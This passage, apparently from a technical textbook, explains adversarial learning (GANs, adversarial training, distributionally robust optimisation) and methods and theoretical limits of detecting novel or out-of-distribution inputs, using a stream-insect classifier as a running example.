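The planner in the delivery example prepares for an imaginary opponent with a limited budget. Machine learning researchers also train networks against opponents, and they call two different methods "adversarial". In one, two networks compete so that one of them learns the distribution behind some data. In the other, a classifier trains on inputs that an opponent has altered to cause as many mistakes as possible. Researchers designed neither method for unknown unknowns, but they have since applied both to inputs that differ from the training data.

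### A generator and a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the first method. A generator network turns random numbers into, for example, pictures of insects. A discriminator network receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. The discriminator's training raises the following value, and the generator's training lowers it:

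value = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for picture x. To find the best discriminator, let p be the probability of a picture in the real data and q its probability under the generator. The picture contributes p × log D + q × log(1 − D) to the value. The slope of this expression is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

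D = p / (p + q)

If larvae with a dark band make up 30 percent of the real pictures and 10 percent of the generated ones, the best estimate of the probability that such a picture is real is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the generator matches the data exactly, the best estimate is 0.5 for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the value reaches its minimum only in that case.

For a picture that neither source ever produces, p and q are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. The picture adds nothing to the value whatever the discriminator outputs, so training doesn't favour any particular output. If all the real and generated pictures show insects, the discriminator's estimate for a twig could be anything from 0 to 1. The discriminator is therefore unreliable for novelty detection, because training ensures a sensible estimate only for the kinds of picture that appear in the game.

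The generator makes each new picture in a single pass, without a Markov chain, but it provides no explicit density, so it can't calculate how probable a given picture is. The Glow network could do this for a picture of a house number, although the result was misleading.

### Why a generator can leave out a species

Suppose that half of the real pictures show *Calineuria* and half show *Doroneuria*, but the generator produces only *Calineuria*. The best discriminator gives *Calineuria* pictures 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3, and *Doroneuria* pictures 0.5/(0.5 + 0), or 1. With base-2 logarithms, the value of the game is −1.38, compared with −2 for a perfect generator, so the generator gets a worse score for leaving out *Doroneuria*.

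The problem arises because the networks take turns. While the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower the value most by switching entirely to *Doroneuria*. The discriminator then adapts, the two estimates swap, and the generator does best by switching back. In principle this could continue indefinitely without the generator producing both species at the same time.

Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar failure, which they call the Helvetica scenario. If the generator trains too long between discriminator updates, it turns many different random numbers into the same picture. They also prove that the generator converges to the real distribution if the discriminator reaches its best answer at every step and the generator's distribution changes only slightly each time. But training a real network adjusts its weights instead of changing the distribution directly, so the proof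 doesn't cover real networks.

Researchers call such gaps missing modes, and they can be hard to notice. Every generated *Calineuria* may look perfect, and without a density users can't calculate the probability of *Doroneuria*. They have to draw many samples and check what is missing, which requires knowing what should be there.

### A posterior without a formula

The formula for the best discriminator is also useful in variational inference, which normally requires a formula for the density of q, the approximation to the posterior. This requirement is one reason for using independent Gaussians for q.

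Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *Adversarial Variational Bayes*, remove this requirement for variational autoencoders. Their encoder takes a picture and some random numbers and outputs a code. Its codes can have almost any distribution, including one with correlations or several peaks, but nobody can write down the density of that distribution. The evidence lower bound requires it in one place:

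bound = average log-likelihood of the picture − average of log[q(code | picture) / prior(code)]

A discriminator can estimate the missing ratio. It learns to distinguish codes that the encoder produced for a picture from codes drawn from the prior, so its best estimate of the probability that a code came from the encoder is q/(q + prior). If D is the discriminator's output, the ratio of q to the prior is D/(1 − D). For example, an output of 0.75 gives a ratio of 3. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) sets out the full equations.

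Mescheder and colleagues show that the method gives the exact posterior if the networks have unlimited flexibility. With real networks, the ratio is only an estimate. If the discriminator underestimates it, the calculated bound is too high and may exceed the log evidence, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Training against the worst input

The second kind of adversarial learning is easiest to understand with a linear classifier. Suppose it multiplies three inputs by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5 and adds the results. It answers *Calineuria* if the total is positive and *Doroneuria* if negative. For the inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3. This total is the margin, or how far the classifier is from changing its answer.

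An opponent may change each input by at most 0.1. The worst change lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second, which reduces the margin by

0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35

The margin is now −0.05, so the answer changes to *Doroneuria*. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would have this effect.

The difference between the effects of random and worst-case changes grows with the number of inputs. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each value may change by 8/255, about 3 percent of its range. The worst change then shifts the weighted total by 0.96, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.017. Neural networks aren't linear, but this helps explain why they can cope with random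 noise and still fail on a change that people barely notice.

The limit in these examples is an L∞ limit, which applies to the largest change in any one input. An L2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 limit of 0.1, the worst reduction in the three-input example is 0.1 × √(1 + 4 + 0.25) = 0.23, so the margin stays positive at 0.07. The classifier is therefore robust under an L2 limit of 0.1 but not under an L∞ limit of 0.1.

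Adversarial training uses the following objective, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give in symbols:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over all examples, of [the largest error that any allowed change can cause]

Each altered example keeps its original label. Neural networks have no simple formula for the worst change, so the program searches for it in small steps. Ten steps are common for CIFAR-10, and according to Bartoldson and colleagues, they make each round of training take about nine times as much computation. The search can miss the worst change, so a network that passes a test using one search may still fail against a better one.

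### Moving the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation lets the opponent alter the distribution as a whole instead of limiting the change to each example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, study an adversary that can move the training distribution within a set distance. One suitable distance is the smallest average amount by which the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. The objective is then

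choose the weights that minimise [the largest average error under any distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution]

Suppose the linear classifier has ten pictures, five with a margin of 0.3 and five with a margin of 1.4. Flipping the answer for a picture requires changing every input by slightly more than the margin divided by 3.5, which is about 0.086 for the first five and 0.4 for the others. An opponent limited to 0.1 for each picture can flip the first five. An opponent limited to an average of 0.1 can distribute a total change of 1.0 across the ten pictures. Flipping the first five uses about 0.43, which leaves enough to flip one of the others, for a total of six.

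Searching over all nearby distributions sounds much harder than searching over changes to one picture. A program can simplify the problem by charging the opponent a price γ for each unit of movement instead of setting a budget. It can then treat each picture x separately and look for the altered picture x′ with the highest value of

error at x′ − γ × distance from x to x′

If a flipped answer counts as an error of 1, the opponent gains by flipping a picture only when the penalty for doing so is below 1. When γ is 3, the penalty is about 0.26 for each of the first five pictures and 1.2 for each of the others, so the opponent flips only the first five. When γ is 2, the penalty for each of the others falls to 0.8, so the opponent flips all ten.

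This opponent can move probability to possibilities that had none, such as pictures that were not in the training data, which the opponent in the delivery example could not do. The method can therefore protect against some kinds of distribution shift, but the protection depends on how the designer measures distance. Dimmer lighting may change every pixel by a large amount, so a dimly lit copy of a picture can be far from the original even though a person would see the same insect.

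The opponent also can't introduce an unlisted kind of object if each picture keeps its label when the opponent changes it. With a large enough budget, the opponent could turn a picture of a *Calineuria* into a picture of a twig, but training would then teach the classifier to call the twig *Calineuria*.

### Changes nobody trained for

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines a threat model as the set of altered versions of each input that an adversary may use. An adversary is unforeseen if its set includes every alteration used in training and also some others.

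Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well robustness carries over to such alterations. They trained 48 networks against eight kinds of distortion, using 100 classes from the ImageNet photographs. For each kind, they compared a network's accuracy with the best they could achieve by training against that kind. A score of 100 means the two are equal. The "unforeseen" score is the average over six kinds, including warping, fog, snow and changes to the compressed image file. A program chose the details of each distortion to cause errors.

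| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | L∞ score | L2 score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, best setting for unforeseen distortions | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, best setting | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carries over, since moderate L∞ training tripled the unforeseen score. But raising the limit on L∞ changes from 4 to 32 improved the L∞ score by 16 points and reduced the unforeseen score by more than 10. A team that tested only L∞ changes would have picked the network that did worse on unforeseen distortions. Training against both L∞ and L2 changes took twice the computation of L2 training alone and added only 0.2 points. By comparison, networks trained against a particular kind of distortion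 could score above 80 on that kind.

Methods without an adversary also helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised a standard network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2. It also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images, from 94.2 to 95.1 percent, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it.

Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes that no adversary chose. In *RobustBench*, which presents a public benchmark for robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4 percent of the pictures correctly, while the three networks trained against L∞ changes classified only 22.0 to 38.8 percent correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, but they report that adversarial training helps on average across many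 kinds of corruption.

Kang and colleagues chose or invented all six "unforeseen" distortions, which were new only to the networks. They do not claim to cover every possible attack. Real distortions that nobody has thought of could be easier or harder than these six.

### The best results so far

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the stated limit. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's figure if someone finds a stronger attack. The first two rows of the table show the top entries on RobustBench in April 2026. The ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones.

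| Collection | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An ordinary network on the same CIFAR-10 list has a robust accuracy of 0.00 percent, so adversarial training works against the changes it trains for. The ImageNet figure may be too high. It was measured with the standard attacks on a network that uses a method called MeanSparse. Stronger attacks reduced the MeanSparse results from 75.28 to 73.10 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 44.78 to 42.25 percent on CIFAR-100, and the method lost first place on both lists as a result.

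The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it on 300 million synthetic pictures. They also studied how robustness improves with scale by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million pictures. They fitted the results with a formula of the form

error = A / (parameters)^α + B / (training pictures)^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. They therefore predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billion times fewer.

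They then showed altered pictures to people in a small study and estimated that people would also reach only about 90 percent robust accuracy. The attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct, so a network could reach 100 percent only by giving those pictures different labels from the ones people give.

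Later work has not changed this picture much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger networks are generally more robust on ImageNet, but that larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones. It also reports that better synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network first on CIFAR-10. But Bunzel notes that the newest networks on RobustBench date from 2024, so the record could be unchanged either because progress has stalled or because researchers have stopped submitting to the list.

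### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually give their accuracy on ordinary pictures but rarely give the accuracy of a comparable network without adversarial training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 robust networks from RobustBench, in four groups defined by picture collection and type of limit. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture was available, the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the group. They were on average 8 to 29 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design.

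The gap to the best classifier overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because that classifier may have a better design or more training data. The comparisons by architecture are fairer, but an exact match was available for only 90 of the networks. The accuracies of the ordinary networks also came from different sources with different training methods. Bunzel recommends repeating the comparison under a single protocol.

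Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose every error is equally serious and an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 then makes fewer errors overall than RobustBench's ordinary network, which is 94.78 percent accurate, once attackers have altered about 1.5 percent of the inputs. Against the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5 percent accurate, the break-even point is about 7 percent. In a stream survey, where nobody is trying to mislead the classifier, the extra errors on ordinary pictures could easily outweigh the benefit.

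### Generated unknowns

The training set of the stream-insect classifier contained no examples of unlisted things. A generator can produce some. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a method that Neal and colleagues published in 2018, which has three steps:

1. **Train the parts.** Train a classifier on the K listed classes, an encoder that turns pictures into codes, and a generator that turns codes into pictures.
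2. **Generate unknowns.** Start with the code of a real picture and look for a nearby code whose picture gets a low score for every listed class.
3. **Train again.** Train a new classifier with K + 1 classes, using the generated pictures as examples of the extra class.

In the second step, the program minimises

(distance from the original code)² + log(1 + sum of e^score over the listed classes)

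If a real *Calineuria* scores 5 for *Calineuria* and 0 for *Doroneuria*, the second term is about 5.0 (with natural logarithms). For a picture that scores −3 on both, it is about 0.1. The program therefore picks the new code over the original as long as the squared distance between them is less than about 4.9. The resulting picture should look almost like a stonefly without being one of the listed kinds. With 54 taxa, the new classifier would have a 55th output for everything else.

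According to *Recognition Awareness* (2021), the method assumes that a classifier gives low scores to objects outside its listed classes. This is a serious weakness, because the worst errors occur when a classifier is confident about such an object. If it gives a twig a high score for *Calineuria*, the search, which keeps only low-scoring pictures, will reject pictures of twigs. The extra class would then lack examples of the objects that cause the worst errors.

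Another limitation is that the generator learned from pictures of listed insects, so it is unlikely to produce a convincing leaf or worm. It may also miss some modes of its training data. The generated pictures may help to draw a tighter boundary around the listed taxa, but they reveal little about how the classifier will treat objects far outside that boundary. A new species that looks exactly like a listed one would still fall inside the boundary.

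Other researchers use different substitutes for unknowns. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns* (2022) reports that Zhou and colleagues create them by blending the features of known examples. The paper's own method uses the backgrounds of real photographs. For a stream survey, photographs of real leaves and twigs would probably be better than either, because the designers already know that nets bring them up. But the classifier could still fail on something nobody thought to photograph.

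It is also unclear whether generated unknowns are needed. *Open-set recognition: A good closed-set classifier is all you need*, a 2022 paper cited in *Dynamic Against Dynamic* (2024), argues in its title that they are not. On this view, a designer should first improve the classifier's accuracy on the listed classes and then reject any input whose highest raw score is low. This is simpler than training a generator, but it also fails when the classifier gives an unlisted object a high score.

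## Can a system notice an input its model does not cover?

One way to do novelty detection is to reject an input when its highest raw score is low. Other methods use the classifier's confidence, the input's distance from the training examples, or how well a network can reconstruct the input. Each method gives the input a novelty score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm for an input of a kind the model covers, and a missed novelty is a novel input that raises no alarm.

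### How to grade a detector

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of novel inputs a detector catches against its false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives three known insects novelty scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two novel ones scores of 3 and 5. The novel insect has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

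The AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it can hide how the detector performs at the threshold its users need. In his 2016 address, Dietterich describes a detector trained on the letters A and B and tested on the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. The AUROC also doesn't account for how common novel inputs are. If one input in 100 were novel, this detector would raise about 500 alarms per 1,000 inputs, of which only about ten would be for novel inputs.

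### Uncertain inputs and unknown inputs

In *Learning and the Unknown*, Terrance Boult and colleagues argue that unknown inputs differ from uncertain ones and may not look uncertain to the system, so rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough. They argue that adding a "garbage" class for things of no interest is not enough either.

*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists four threats to a classifier. An input may have ambiguous features, resemble training examples with unreliable labels, resemble very few training examples, or belong to a class absent from training. Only the last involves a novel class, but any of the other three can make the classifier's prediction uncertain.

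*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured two ways that uncertainty scores fail to separate known from novel images on ImageNet. Many ImageNet pictures show several things at once, such as objects from two different classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores could barely distinguish these pictures from pictures of things outside all the classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. A classifier was also as certain about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as it was about ordinary photographs. When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of the known images, detectors using such scores also accepted over 60 percent of the novel ones, on average across 14 networks.

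### The main scores

The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some pattern. For each class, the network multiplies the features by that class's weights and adds up the results. The sum is the raw score, or logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all the classes

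Softmax confidence is the highest probability that the softmax function assigns to any class. It depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't reflect their absolute size. With two classes, an image with logits of 10 and 6 and an image with logits of 4 and 0 both get a confidence of 98.2 percent. The maximum logit distinguishes them, since it is 10 for the first and 4 for the second.

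Distance methods compare an input's features with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from a class average, relative to how much they normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features both average 5 for *Calineuria*, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image with values of 6 and 5 is at distance 1, while an image with values of 5 and 6 is at distance 10. The full formula also accounts for correlations between features.

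Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image and then redraw it. A poor copy suggests that the image is novel. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich gives an early example from NavLab, a self-driving van of the 1990s. Its network predicted both the steering angle and the camera image it had just received. If the predicted image was poor, the steering angle was suspect too. But a network with too much capacity learns to compress any image, including novel ones, and Dietterich says very few people can get the method to work.

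The same talk reports a 2020 comparison by his student Risheek Garrepalli on CIFAR-100. The classifier was trained on 80 of the 100 classes, and the other 20 were novel.

| Score | An input looks novel if | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | its highest logit is low | 0.72 |
| Entropy | its probabilities are spread over many classes | 0.68 |
| Softmax confidence | its highest probability is low | 0.67 |
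| Isolation forest | random cuts quickly separate its features from the rest | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor | it is farther from its neighbours than they are from theirs | 0.44 |

The two distance methods at the bottom did no better than guessing. This was surprising because distance works well on ordinary tables of measurements. In the iris flower dataset, for example, a species with short petals lies far from two others with long ones. A network's learned features evidently didn't separate novel images this way.

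### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) hypothesize that the maximum logit works because novel images lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that images from the other four mostly landed near the centre of the feature space, between the clusters of known classes. An image of a known class had about ten features with values above 1, compared with about six for a novel image.

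To test this, they needed to know which features respond to the object in a picture and which to the background. They used photographs with the objects' outlines marked and blurred only the object. A feature whose value falls when the object is blurred depends at least partly on the object. The outline survives the blurring, so the test can miss features that respond only to shape. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and trains, and tested it on pictures of those classes and seven others, including cats and buses.

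For the picture with the highest novelty score, the researchers calculated how much each type of feature had lowered the top logit, compared with the average for the class the network chose. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of the total drop of 7.5. Across all 857 novel pictures, these features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score, as the hypothesis predicts.

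The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They also expected better features to help. On CIFAR-100, with ten known and ten novel classes, also training on the remaining 80 classes raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.76 to 0.89, but the Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.59.

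A detector that depends on familiar features can miss something new when it appears alongside them. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. The trunk, ears and legs activate the usual elephant features, so the elephant logit is high. If no feature responds to wings on an elephant, the wings don't lower that logit. A familiar object next to a novel one causes the same problem, although a system can reduce it by finding each object first and scoring them separately.

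Later papers try to recover the missing evidence. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats whatever the familiar features can't explain as a sign of novelty, and reports fewer missed anomalies. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the network often does compute useful features but gives them small weights because they don't help distinguish the known classes. Their score uses the features both before and after weighting. Removing either part made the results worse, which supports their explanation.

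Neither remedy would necessarily help with a new class that closely resembles a known one. The more similar the two are, the more confidently a classifier tends to mistake the new class for the known one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". In a stream survey, an undescribed stonefly is therefore likely to be harder to detect as new than a twig.

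### Features from foundation models

The best recent results come from changing the features instead of the score. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are large networks that Meta trained on huge collections of unlabeled images, so their features aren't limited to what separates a short list of classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 features, without further training, beat earlier detectors when ImageNet is the known data. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets. This fits the idea that training on a fixed list of classes suppresses features that would help detect other classes.

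*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to DINOv3 features without class labels. The method's average AUROC over nine image comparisons was 0.984 with a small network, 0.990 with a medium one and 0.994 with a large one. A method based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, averaged 0.742. Distance was no better than guessing in 2020, but it works very well on these tests.

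Most of the nine comparisons were probably easy, because even the small network scored close to 1 on them. On the hardest, the AUROC was 0.864 for the small network and 0.970 for the large one. If a network was trained on images from across the internet, its training data probably included many of the "novel" kinds of object. The tests therefore show that it can separate listed kinds from other familiar ones, but they give less evidence that it can notice a kind absent from its training data.

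### Is the whole approach mistaken?

Li and colleagues think these detectors measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and an uncertainty score measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Nothing in training required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

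The researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier with access to examples of both the known and the novel features, to see how much of the error a better score could remove. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on unlisted classes chosen to be difficult. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear oracle might do better. However, a real detector has no novel examples to learn from.

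Detection also depends on which features the detector uses. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what the novel inputs will be.

The usual fixes, which train a model on examples from outside its classes, have similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they do cups. In another test, they trained a network to be unsure about a varied set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the test sets containing unlisted classes, but reduced accuracy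 by over 10 percent on distorted pictures of the known classes. That loss matters to a survey team that wants a dimly lit stonefly identified rather than rejected.

A defender of novelty detection could reply that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. The DINOv3 results support this, and Li and colleagues themselves say that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their evidence is strongest against detectors that learn their features only from the listed classes, and against expecting any detector to catch novelties that closely resemble known things.

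### When detection can be learned

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee to detect novel inputs better than chance without assumptions about which novelties matter. This is because, for any detector that accepts some inputs as familiar, there could be a source of novel inputs that produces only ones it accepts.

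Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough known examples, gets as close as we like to the best possible error, whatever the novel inputs are within a given class of cases. They prove that detection is not learnable if known and novel inputs may overlap without restriction. For example, no detector can separate overhead photographs of two species that look identical from that angle.

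Detecting inputs a model does not cover can be impossible even when they do not overlap with the inputs it does cover. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR images, so the theorem is little help in practice. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work in every case.

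Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are too pessimistic about practice, though they agree that a lack of overlap isn't enough. Suppose known insects have measured 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on some scale, and a new one measures 0.6. The three earlier measurements are consistent with the known species covering the whole range from 0 to 1, but also with a novel species occupying the gaps.

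Now suppose that known and novel insects always differ by more than 0.05. An insect that measures 0.52 must be known, because it is within 0.05 of a known insect that measured 0.5. A detector that accepts only inputs within 0.05 of a known example never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the known range. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumption.

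| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Known and novel inputs don't overlap | Not in general |
| A fixed minimum gap separates them | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the known region has no holes or dents (it is convex) | Not with two or more measurements |
| The same, and the known inputs have a probability density | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it takes |

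In the second and third cases, a sufficient number of examples can be stated in advance if the known inputs fit in a region of limited size, but that number may be enormous. If every value between 0 and 1 must be within 0.05 of an example, one measurement takes at least ten examples and ten measurements take at least ten billion. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like these.

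### Guarantees from unlabelled data

*(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a method with a different kind of guarantee, which Dietterich published with Liu and others in 2018. The method needs a clean sample of known things and an unlabelled sample in which a share α is novel. A survey team could use its labelled insects as the clean sample and the raw contents of a net as the unlabelled one.

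For any threshold, let F(known) be the share of known inputs that score below it, and F(mixed) the share of the unlabelled sample that does. The share of novelties below the threshold, which the detector would miss, is

F(novel) = [F(mixed) − (1 − α) × F(known)] / α

Suppose that novel inputs make up 20 percent of the mixed sample (α = 0.2), and that 90 percent of known inputs and 75 percent of the mixed sample score below the threshold. The team can then calculate, without identifying any of the novel inputs, that the detector misses (0.75 − 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.2, or 15 percent, of them.

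The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability the missed share exceeds its target by no more than a small margin. The theorem gives the necessary sample size, which grows rapidly as novel inputs become rarer. For a margin of five percentage points and 95 percent probability, each sample needs about 7,900 examples if half of the mixed inputs are novel, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if one in a hundred is.

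The method also needs α, which can't always be determined from the data. If the team guesses 0.3 instead of 0.2 in the example, the formula gives 40 percent missed novelties instead of 15, so guessing too high leads to a stricter threshold and more false alarms. Guessing too low is dangerous because the formula then underestimates how many novelties are missed. Future novelties must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover a species that first arrives next year.

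### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can guarantee a chosen false alarm rate, however poor the novelty score is. Suppose a team sets aside 99 known insects that it did not use for training and calculates a novelty score for each. If the next known insect is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). An alarm that goes off when the new score is among the five highest therefore has a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

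This controls only the rate of false alarms. A useless score would also have a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but it would miss 95 percent of novel inputs. In Dietterich's test with letters, a conformal method based on the classifier did worse than the separate anomaly detector.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 90 percent of known larvae are *Calineuria* and never trigger an alarm, half of the *Doroneuria* could trigger one and the overall rate would still be 5 percent. Dietterich cites a proof by Barber and colleagues that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible. The 5 percent rate no longer holds if the team moves to another river, because exchangeability then fails.

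### Waiting for more evidence

Detection becomes easier if the system can wait for more inputs. A change-point test checks whether the most recent k inputs have a different distribution from the k before them. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 10 percent of known inputs and 30 percent of novel ones. A single alarm is weak evidence that an input is novel, but if every input becomes novel, the number of alarms per 100 inputs rises from about 10 to about 30, while chance alone would typically change it by about four.

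The drawback, as Dietterich points out, is a delay of k inputs. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If only 5 percent of the inputs become novel, the alarm rate rises from 10 to 11 percent, and the groups would need nearly 30,000 inputs each for that difference to be four times as large as typical chance variation. Even then, the test shows that something has changed without identifying which inputs are novel.

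Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studies a case where a system must wait for several readings to detect a fault. A rain gauge blocked by dust reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a single zero is weak evidence of a blockage even when nearby stations report rain. Suppose a working gauge reads zero on 20 percent of the days when its neighbours report rain, independently each time. It would read zero on five such days in a row only about 0.03 percent of the time. Waiting for five rainy days means losing data if the gauge is blocked, but raising an alarm sooner may send a technician on a wasted trip.

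Comparing neighbouring gauges works only if they don't fail together. Tematelewo found that four existing methods performed poorly on large clusters of blocked gauges, like those a dust storm might cause. Two new methods that analyse all the gauges jointly did better on these clusters.

### Paying people to find confident errors

People can also search for errors that a classifier's own scores don't reveal. Random checks are slow when errors are rare. If a classifier labels 10,000 images with high confidence and gets 100 wrong, checking 200 at random will find about two errors.

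In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more for errors it made with high confidence. The workers could look anywhere on the web, so they could find kinds of page that were missing from the classifier's data.

Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Horvitz (2017) instead search among inputs the system has already received. Their method groups the confidently classified inputs by similar features, then asks a person to label examples from each group. As errors turn up, it gradually selects more examples from the groups that contain them. In one of their examples, all the dogs in a classifier's training data are black, and it labels white dogs as cats. If 80 of the 100 errors above were in a group of 400 white animals, 200 checks in that group would find about 40 of them, although the method would first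 need some checks to identify the group.

Both methods need people who can recognise the right answer. Anyone can see that a white dog isn't a cat, but few people could tell that a stonefly belongs to a species nobody has described.

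## Why does a language model answer the same question differently each time?

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can answer the same question differently each time, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same photograph the same label. The variation comes partly from deliberate random sampling and partly from rounding errors, and it reveals less about an answer's reliability than people might expect.

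### Choosing the next token

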